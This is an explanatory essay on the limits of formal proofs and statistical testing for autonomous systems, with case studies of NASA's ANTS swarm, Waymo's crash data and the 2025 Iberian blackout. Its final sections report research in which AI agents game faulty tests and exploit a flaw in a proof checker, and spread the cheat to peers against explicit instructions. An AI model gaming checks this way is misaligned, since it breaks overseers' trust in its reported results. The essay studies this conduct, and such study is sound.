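NASA faced this problem with the Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS), its concept for exploring asteroids with 1,000 spacecraft. Hinchey, Sterritt and colleagues explain in *Swarm-Based Space Exploration* that most of the expected losses would come from collisions with asteroids or other spacecraft in the swarm, because the spacecraft had only solar sails and could barely manoeuvre. A warning relayed through Earth could arrive too late to prevent a collision. The swarm would also have to protect its sails from solar storms by changing course or entering sleep mode.

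Distance also made software errors more serious. Rouff and colleagues note that the swarm would be out of contact for long periods, so staff on Earth might not be able to see or correct an error after launch. Many of the likely errors were race conditions, which occur only when messages arrive in a particular order. To find them all by testing, engineers would have to try every possible combination of the spacecraft's states. Even if each of the 1,000 spacecraft had only three states, the number of combinations would have 478 digits. Engineers usually test a simplified model with fewer states instead, but Rouff and colleagues warn that this can hide errors.

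NASA therefore set up a project called Formal Approaches to Swarm Technology (FAST) to look for a suitable formal method, meaning a mathematical language for describing a system precisely enough to prove things about it. The team surveyed many such methods, chose four, and used each to describe part of a leader, the type of spacecraft that directs the others.

| Method | What it expressed well | What it lacked |
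|---|---|---|
| Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) | Messages within and between spacecraft, including race conditions | Any way to evaluate emergent behaviour |
| Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems (WSCCS) | How often a spacecraft chooses each action, and with what priority | A memory for changing goals, and tools for calculating the behaviour of more than two spacecraft |
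| X-Machines | Goals and a model of the surroundings, both of which can change | Strong means of predicting what one or more spacecraft will do |
| Unity Logic | The conditions for moving from one state to another | Abstract ideas such as mission goals, and any account of why a spacecraft chooses an action |

Rouff and colleagues thought WSCCS the most promising for emergent behaviour. In their example, a leader is always communicating, reasoning or processing data. After communicating or reasoning, it has a 50 percent chance of communicating next, a 25 percent chance of reasoning and a 25 percent chance of processing. After processing, it either processes again or switches to reasoning, with equal probability. Applying these probabilities over many steps shows that the leader will spend a third of its time in each state, whatever it does first.

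This result is correct for one spacecraft, but we can infer little from it about a swarm. In *Verification of Emergent Behaviors in Swarm-based Systems*, Rouff, Vanderbilt and colleagues extend the calculation to two leaders, which have nine pairs of states and 196 combinations of actions, and then to any number of leaders. They multiply the weights of the leaders' separate choices, which amounts to assuming that no leader's choice affects another's. Emergent behaviour comes from interaction, which this calculation leaves out, so it couldn't reveal, for example, that the leaders would flood one another with requests.

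None of the four formal methods could express how a spacecraft would know it had met its goals, or how it would form new ones. The FAST team listed both as necessary for a swarm such as ANTS, so the methods were weakest where the swarm was meant to direct itself.

In *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, Hinchey, Rash and colleagues propose combining the four methods as linked views of the same spacecraft. CSP describes the messages, X-Machines the memory, WSCCS the probabilities and Unity Logic the conditions for each step, with cross-references between them. The researchers wanted to merge the methods more tightly, but ran out of money and time. They conclude that the combination can specify and even predict emergent behaviour in a mission like ANTS. However, their worked example describes the states and messages of a leader and contains no proof about the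 swarm as a whole.

ANTS never flew, so nobody tested the approach on a real mission. FAST fell short because the team lacked a good mathematical account of how 1,000 learning machines interact, and tools that could calculate with it. Undecidability doesn't explain the shortfall, since every spacecraft would have had finite memory.

### What if the model of the world is wrong?

A better formal method would still have depended on assumptions about the physical world, a problem NASA had met before. The Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the jolt of its unfolding legs registered as a landing, so the software switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Rouff and colleagues trace the loss to one missing line of code. A proof that the engines would stop once the leg sensors reported a landing could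 have been valid, but the mistake was to assume that such a report meant the lander was on the ground.

David Dalrymple and colleagues made this dependence explicit in a 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of serious harm per year. Melo and colleagues see their proposal as support for a similar programme by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue for building AI systems from components with proven safety properties.

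A valid safety proof does not guarantee safe behaviour if one of its premises is false. Suppose a delivery robot can see everyone within five metres and needs one second and one metre to stop. The proof uses a world model in which nobody approaches faster than three metres per second. In the second the robot takes to stop, a person covers at most three metres and the robot one, which is less than five metres in total, so the robot always stops before anyone reaches it. Then somebody on an electric scooter approaches at six metres per second and hits the robot while it is still moving.

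Andrew Dickson, a critic of this approach, argued in 2024 that such failures would be hardest to avoid where the stakes are highest. To prove that an AI system won't cause a pandemic or manipulate voters, researchers would need accurate models of human bodies or societies and accurate measurements of their present state, and they have neither.

Supporters reply that a world model only has to put reliable limits on what could happen, not predict what will. The robot's designers could assume that anyone may approach from any direction at up to eight metres per second. If the robot drives at half its former speed, it can stop within a quarter of a metre in half a second, while the fastest person covers four metres. The new proof covers the scooter and doesn't depend on predicting where anyone will go, but deliveries will take longer. Dalrymple and colleagues also want world models to include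 uncertainty about the model itself. A monitor can compare the model with events during operation and switch the system to a safer mode when the two don't match.

The reply is convincing when harm depends on a few physical quantities, such as speed and distance, for which engineers can set generous limits. It is weaker when an AI system can cause harm by talking to people, because a limit loose enough to cover everything a person might do after reading a message would rule out almost every message. Even then, a written world model is better than informal confidence because other people can read its premises and look for false ones.

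### How far has verification come?

Researchers can now routinely verify small neural networks. A standard example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Engineers compressed its large table of advice into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that some never advise a turn in certain situations.

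Each neuron in such a network is either on or off, which gives up to 2^300 combinations, far too many to check individually. Modern tools instead calculate upper and lower limits for every neuron over a range of inputs. If the worst output those limits allow is acceptable, the proof is complete. If not, the tool splits the range or fixes a neuron as on or off, then tries again on each smaller case. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2025, and its developers report that it can handle some image networks with millions of parameters.

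In the worst case, the number of smaller cases grows exponentially. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. If so, no known method is fast in every case. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, but worst-case hardness doesn't prove that. Katz and colleagues had already shown that verifying networks like those of ACAS Xu is hard in much the same sense, and they were still able to verify the ACAS Xu networks.

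The largest language models are many thousands of times bigger than the networks in these competitions, but size may not be the main obstacle. A typical competition problem is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of an image could change the label that a network gives it. Engineers can write this as a set of limits on numbers, but nobody knows how to do the same for "does not mislead the user".

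Ordinary software is easier to specify, and AI systems have become good at proving that it meets its specification. The proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, and on 27 percent in Lean, which automates less of it. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

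By early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The researcher Kiran Gopinathan then tested the program with many malformed files. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found a crash in a part the proof didn't cover and a memory error in the Lean software the program runs on.

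Specifications can also leave things out. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. As AI systems take over writing the proofs, people will have to put more of their effort into deciding what to prove. People don't have to trust the system that writes a proof, because a small, separate program checks it. A company that runs only programs whose proofs pass this check can use an AI system to write the proofs without first verifying the AI system itself.

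## How much can testing and experience establish?

Most autonomous systems go into service without a proof of safety, because nobody can fully specify what they must never do. People trust them mainly because of how they have behaved in tests and in use, but there is a statistical limit to what such a record can establish.

### What does a clean record show?

Suppose a delivery robot crosses n roads without hitting anyone. Assume that every crossing carries the same probability p of a collision, and that the crossings are independent, so a collision at one makes a collision at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of n safe crossings in a row is (1 − p)^n. A robot with a high p would probably have hit someone by now, so an assessor can rule out any p that makes the clean record too unlikely. By convention, that means a chance below 5 percent. The largest p that remains satisfies:

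(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 safe crossings, the upper bound is one collision per 1,000 crossings. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95 percent confidence attached to this bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of meeting the bound.

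The same reasoning applies to operating time. If serious failures happen once every T hours on average, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−t/T), which falls to 5 percent when t is about 3T. Supporting the claim that serious failures happen at most once every T hours on average therefore takes about 3T hours of operation without a serious failure.

Suppose a company uses an AI system that performs a million actions a day, and will accept one serious failure a year. To show that it meets this target, the system has to run for three years, or about 1.1 billion actions, without a serious failure. After a clean first month, the company can claim only that serious failures happen no more than once every ten days. If one occurs during the test, the total time needed rises to about 4.7 years, and if two occur, to 6.3. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance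 of passing the test, since even one that fails once a decade has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in three years.

### Why can't tests show a rate of one in a billion hours?

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, convert this into a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure over 30 years. That figure covers only one system, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

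By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they found that even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years. They noted that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

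Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is only 50 percent. A 50 percent chance of running a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

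Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid this problem. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that average had nearly quadrupled, but total testing time had grown to 70 times the new average. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and estimated that its testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

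Systems that make few decisions are an exception, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in 16 days. This could help engineers test a spacecraft's rare decisions, provided the simulated decisions resemble the real ones.

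### What do the driverless miles show?

Fatal car crashes are far more common than catastrophic failures in airliners, so road tests can establish more about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate this level of safety by test-driving before selling the cars.

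Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has almost reached that distance. Its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. Most of these miles came from running a taxi service, so they don't contradict the conclusion about tests before release.

They also don't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2016 rate, one would expect about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of none would barely count as evidence of an improvement. If every fatal crash counts regardless of fault, the record includes a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. Counting that death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal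 crashes.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. Chance alone could hardly explain that gap, since a 95 percent interval around three crashes ends below nine. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 percent less frequent.

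An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general finding. It counted crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. The sample was smaller, with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available.

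An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group of people to another, as Philip Koopman warns in a 2025 post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo's data show no sign of this for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, since injury crashes fell by more than 80 percent for each group.

The number of test miles needed depends on the safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby say many people expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a fatality rate 100 times lower than in 2016 would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, about a hundred times what Waymo has driven.

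### How much can earlier evidence add?

Regulators can certify airliners because they don't rely on testing alone. Engineers also analyse the hazards, keep the critical parts simple and check the software against its specification. A formal proof can contribute too. Bloomfield and Rushby call the principle behind this the dependability perspective, which holds that people should have a near-complete understanding of how a critical system works and why it is safe.

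Conservative Bayesian inference combines this kind of evidence with test results. Suppose engineers are 95 percent sure, before any testing, that a system has no dangerous faults. They don't know how often it would fail if it had such faults, so the method assumes the worst case, a failure rate low enough for the system to pass the test but high enough for it to fail afterwards. Even then, after n hours without failure, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is about 96 percent. For someone who started with no knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of about 9 percent.

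Nearly all of that difference comes from the engineers' confidence before the test, which was already 95 percent. The test contributes more over shorter periods. For another n hours, the chance is almost 99 percent.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest extending the claim in stages, a method called bootstrapping. A new aircraft system might fly for only 100,000 hours in its first year, because few aircraft have it. With the tenfold gain from prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to support the claim for that year. The first year's operation then supports the claim for the second, when more aircraft have the system. This avoids a billion hours of testing before the first flight, but passengers carry some of the remaining risk while the evidence builds up.

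This depends on whether the engineers have good reason to be 95 percent sure. One possible reason is that their development method has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 percent takes 18 successes out of 18. But a project counts as a success only if the finished system was ultra-reliable, which can take many years of service to establish. Software projects also differ so much that past ones may be a poor guide to the next.

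For AI, the prior has to be weaker. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that driverless-car software will have faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. An assessor can start instead from a partial belief, such as being 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then searches all the prior distributions that fit this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the driving needed to a feasible distance.

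Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful, and think that systems built on machine learning may not qualify for the method at all, because nobody has a near-complete understanding of a large neural network. They would rather trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assure in the traditional way. They admit that this is hard for a car, because a guard also has to recognise other vehicles and may need AI to do so.

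### What if the system or its surroundings change?

The rule of three assumes that the system being tested stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts test evidence for a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because separating them would leave too few for each. At five million miles a week, a company would have to go more than a year without an update to collect 275 million miles on one version.

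Most updates probably make a car safer, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The only way they saw to rule this out was another long run without failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes newer methods that carry evidence from one version to the next, for example by assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption seems reasonable for a small correction, but for a large one it takes for granted much of what the test was supposed to show. The problem is worse for a system that learns during operation, because it has no fixed version to test.

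Test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow, so it can't show how the cars would perform on a motorway in a blizzard. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

Emergent behaviour can depend on the number of machines as well as on where they operate. Stop-and-go waves, for example, appear only above a critical density of cars. A company could run ten delivery robots in a city for a decade without a jam and still know very little about how a thousand would behave.

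Testers also need to recognise failures, and safety systems make this difficult. If a monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation. In their example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. They show that even a cautious assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

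### Do a thousand copies count as a thousand trials?

Experience from different copies of a system can be added together if each copy meets its own situations. Waymo's cars run much the same software, but a pedestrian who steps into the road in Phoenix has no effect on a car in Los Angeles, so the miles driven by different cars mostly add up.

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark traffic signals, which is a lot of evidence about how a single car handles one. But it was only one trial of how the fleet handles a citywide power cut, and requests for help piled up during it.

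A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two copies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the copies always succeed or fail together. For estimating a failure rate, n copies are then worth about this many independent trials:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between copies, a thousand copies provide about as much evidence as ten independent trials. A million copies provide barely more, because the equivalent number of independent trials can never exceed 1/ρ.

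Copies of one AI model can behave in highly correlated ways when they face similar tasks. Littlewood and Strigini report that even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Copies of a model also share the same training, and so the same blind spots. Suppose one contract in 1,000 contains a clause that a model always misreads. Two reviewers who made errors at that rate independently would both err on one contract in a million, but two copies of the model would both err on one in 1,000. Language models' output is partly random, so copies don't always give the same answer, but this helps little if the model has never learned what the clause means.

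Shared failures also make a clean record less informative. Suppose the system that performs a million actions a day averages one serious failure per million actions. If the failures occur independently, the chance of three clean days in a row is only 5 percent, so three clean days would be good evidence of a lower rate. If the copies instead all fail together, with 365 failures on one day each year, the average is the same but the chance of three clean days is 99 percent.

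## If every part behaves well, does the whole?

On 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. In the half-minute before the collapse, many power plants disconnected from the grid, mostly because devices meant to protect equipment cut them off, and each disconnection made the next one more likely.

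A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever each of its parts has it. If no robot in a fleet contains lead, the fleet contains no lead, and an inspector can establish this by checking one robot at a time. Safety is often not compositional. Suppose each delivery robot obeys a weight limit of 100 kilograms, and a footbridge can carry three tonnes. Forty robots that stop on the bridge together can weigh four tonnes and overload it, although each is within its limit.

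### How did protective disconnections bring down a grid?

The voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators, lines and equipment without delivering net energy. Equipment lowers the voltage when it absorbs reactive power and raises it when it produces reactive power. Long lines that carry little load produce more reactive power than they absorb, so grids tend to have high voltages when demand is light.

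A power plant has overvoltage relays, switches that protect its equipment by disconnecting the plant when the voltage exceeds a set limit. But if the plant was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it stops that absorption and raises the voltage for its neighbours.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) finds no single cause, and calls this the first blackout of its kind in Europe. The main events took place within half an hour:

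| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate twice. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which damps the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises quickly. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
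| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |

Many of the renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) estimate in *The Iberian Blackout* that when these plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars. When they disconnected, the main grid nearby was at 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV. Relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on its local network, where it can be too high even when the main grid voltage is normal.

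The loss of generation also made the frequency fall, so automatic systems cut off pumps and some customers to match demand to supply. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that these systems worked as designed. Their purpose was to stop a fall in frequency, but cutting off demand can raise the voltage further. Operators had faced a similar conflict half an hour earlier, when the standard response to the oscillations left the grid with less room for a rise in voltage.

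### Which plants followed the rules?

Investigators can check whether a relay operated as set and whether its setting complied with grid rules. A relay that disconnects a plant too early may be working correctly but have a bad setting.

The published findings indicate that some plants broke the rules. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), at least ten disconnections did not meet the requirements. Power Magazine adds that some plants had thresholds below the permitted limits, and that some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. *The SO presents its report* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, had already called the disconnections that triggered the collapse incorrect and said that some conventional generators failed to absorb reactive power as required. Red Eléctrica had an obvious interest in blaming the plants, but the ENTSO-E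 panel, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, also found faulty settings and generators that did not perform as required.

Nobody knows which rule or setting applied in many other disconnections, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips around Badajoz and in the other provinces. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the plants' owners said they had no fault records. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to show which of several events came first.

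Some parts of the Iberian grid did not behave well, but the rules would not have guaranteed safety even if everyone had obeyed them. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kV at times, while some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, so a plant could legally disconnect at a voltage the grid was allowed to reach. The rules also let renewable plants ignore the voltage when they absorbed reactive power. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had spotted this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

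The grid also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to switch the reactors on by hand and had no time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations suggest that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. It is less clear whether the grid would have survived if every plant had followed the existing rules.

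### Why isn't it enough to inspect each part?

Suppose five plants have relays that disconnect them at 436, 437, 438, 439 and 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage for the others by 1.2 kV. If the voltage reaches 436 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 437.2 kV. That disconnects the second plant, which raises the voltage to 438.4 kV, and so on until all five have disconnected. If each disconnection adds only 0.9 kV, the voltage stops at 436.9 kV and four plants stay connected. Only the network between the plants differs in the two cases, so inspecting each plant separately would reveal no difference.

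Engineers can describe such cascades with a single number, R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If R stays constant, one initial failure leads on average to this many failures in total:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), for R below 1

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, one initial failure leads to an average total of two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. When R is above 1, failures can multiply until few parts are left to fail. R depends on how strongly the parts affect one another and how close each one is to its limit. In Spain, the voltage had become more variable on the morning of the April 2025 blackout, so R could rise without any change in the plants or their relays. Trading programs that each sell to limit their own losses can worsen a market crash in a similar way.

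A safety claim about a part holds only in a stated setting, and in a tightly connected system that setting consists largely of the other parts. The whole is safe only if the parts' guarantees keep each part within the limits it assumes. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. In Spain, the plants could stay connected only if the voltage stayed below their relay settings, but many guaranteed nothing about the voltage.

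Guarantees that depend on each other don't rule out the parts failing together. If each of two plants is guaranteed to stay connected as long as the other does, both could still go down at once. An engineer also has to show that the system starts within its limits and that no expected disturbance will push a first part out of them.

Safety can be compositional if designers give each part a suitable limit. The footbridge is safe if at most 30 robots may cross it at once, because 30 robots of 100 kilograms weigh no more than three tonnes. Somebody has to calculate that limit from the bridge's strength, and there must be a way to count the robots on it.

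Albustami and Taha propose a calculation of this kind for power grids. For each event that might happen next, such as the loss of a plant, their method estimates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and predicts which relays would act. They tested it on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. It flagged every event that caused a second disconnection before slower controls could respond. It also lists the plants it has too little data to assess. That list might have been long on the real grid, since operators could see little of what rooftop solar panels were doing.

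### Does cheating spread among AI agents?

AI agents that work in a team often read and reuse one another's work, so a fault in one can spread to the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, each with its design and predictions registered in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents from six leading models, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

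Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

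Agents that worked alone cheated in 7 percent of cases. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a single cheat. The cheats in this experiment came from live teammates, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led the next to cheat anyway. The team instructions also stated that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat when they had no teammates.

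In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record showed. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used for most of the experiments. The rate rose from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent in another version of GPT-5.6. A safety test that ran each agent alone would have missed this effect.

An accepted cheat could influence other agents because it seems to permit cheating or because it shows them how to cheat. Vaid's results suggest that both matter. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat therefore doesn't fully prevent other agents from copying it if they can still read it.

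Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, even though the new record was empty. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so regular restarts might reduce this effect.

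### How far did one cheat travel?

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where the honest agents kept silent, the share of cheaters on one problem grew from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, about 40 percent a round.

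Not all of this cheating came from the planted cheater. Each network had 191 live agents, so 11 percent is about 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, and one likely reason is that they had seen honest code fail. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also contained a planted cheater. The evidence that cheating can spread through a large network therefore comes from one programming problem, and nobody yet knows how typical that problem is.

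Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the cheat had no label, one warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In teams with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, warnings kept the share of cheaters after three rounds at 12 percent instead of 30 percent. But after the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Warnings also had little effect when they were notes in the record instead of chat messages.

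One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. In 84 cases it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. By the rule of three, 84 cases without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.6 percent. The result also may not carry over to other settings or other versions of Claude. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

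If every agent follows a rule whatever its teammates do, the team follows it too. Knowing that each agent follows the rule when alone doesn't guarantee this. Developers can test for the stronger property by giving each agent badly behaved teammates. Power plants can't meet an equally strong standard, because no plant can stay connected at every voltage without damage to its equipment.

The design has other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, while in most real work honesty has some chance of success. About 80 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. AI models made the final judgement on which submissions were cheats, although they did not know which condition each one came from.

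### Why couldn't the honest agents stop the cheats?

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Google DeepMind published in September 2026, describes cheating that began without any planted cheater. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures, to 100 agents that all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and read a shared library of every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it.

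After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems correctly. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents shared the exploit through the library and private messages and "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Of the 100 agents, 14 cheated. Nine of them used the flaw without hesitation, and five used it after first holding back. Another 24 objected, and 62 never noticed the flaw. Almost half of the swarm's results were worthless, even though the other 86 agents kept to the rule.

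The rules of the exercise made this possible. The first accepted proof closed a problem for everyone else, so an agent working honestly on a hard problem could lose it to one that cheated with a fraction of the effort. The library also published every accepted proof automatically, including the false ones. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent that changed its mind had seen its peers cheat without consequences and concluded, as the evidence indicated, that the warning about detection was a bluff.

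The objectors warned their peers, filed bug reports, proposed repairs and demanded that the organisers reopen the problems. But they had no way to challenge a result, remove a false proof from the library or penalise a cheater. Their reports went to a channel that nobody read until the run was over. At least one objector refused to prove more theorems until the organisers had dealt with the cheating, which left more problems for the cheaters. Vaid's further explanation is that warnings mostly fail once a system has accepted a cheat, and here the checker accepted every one immediately.

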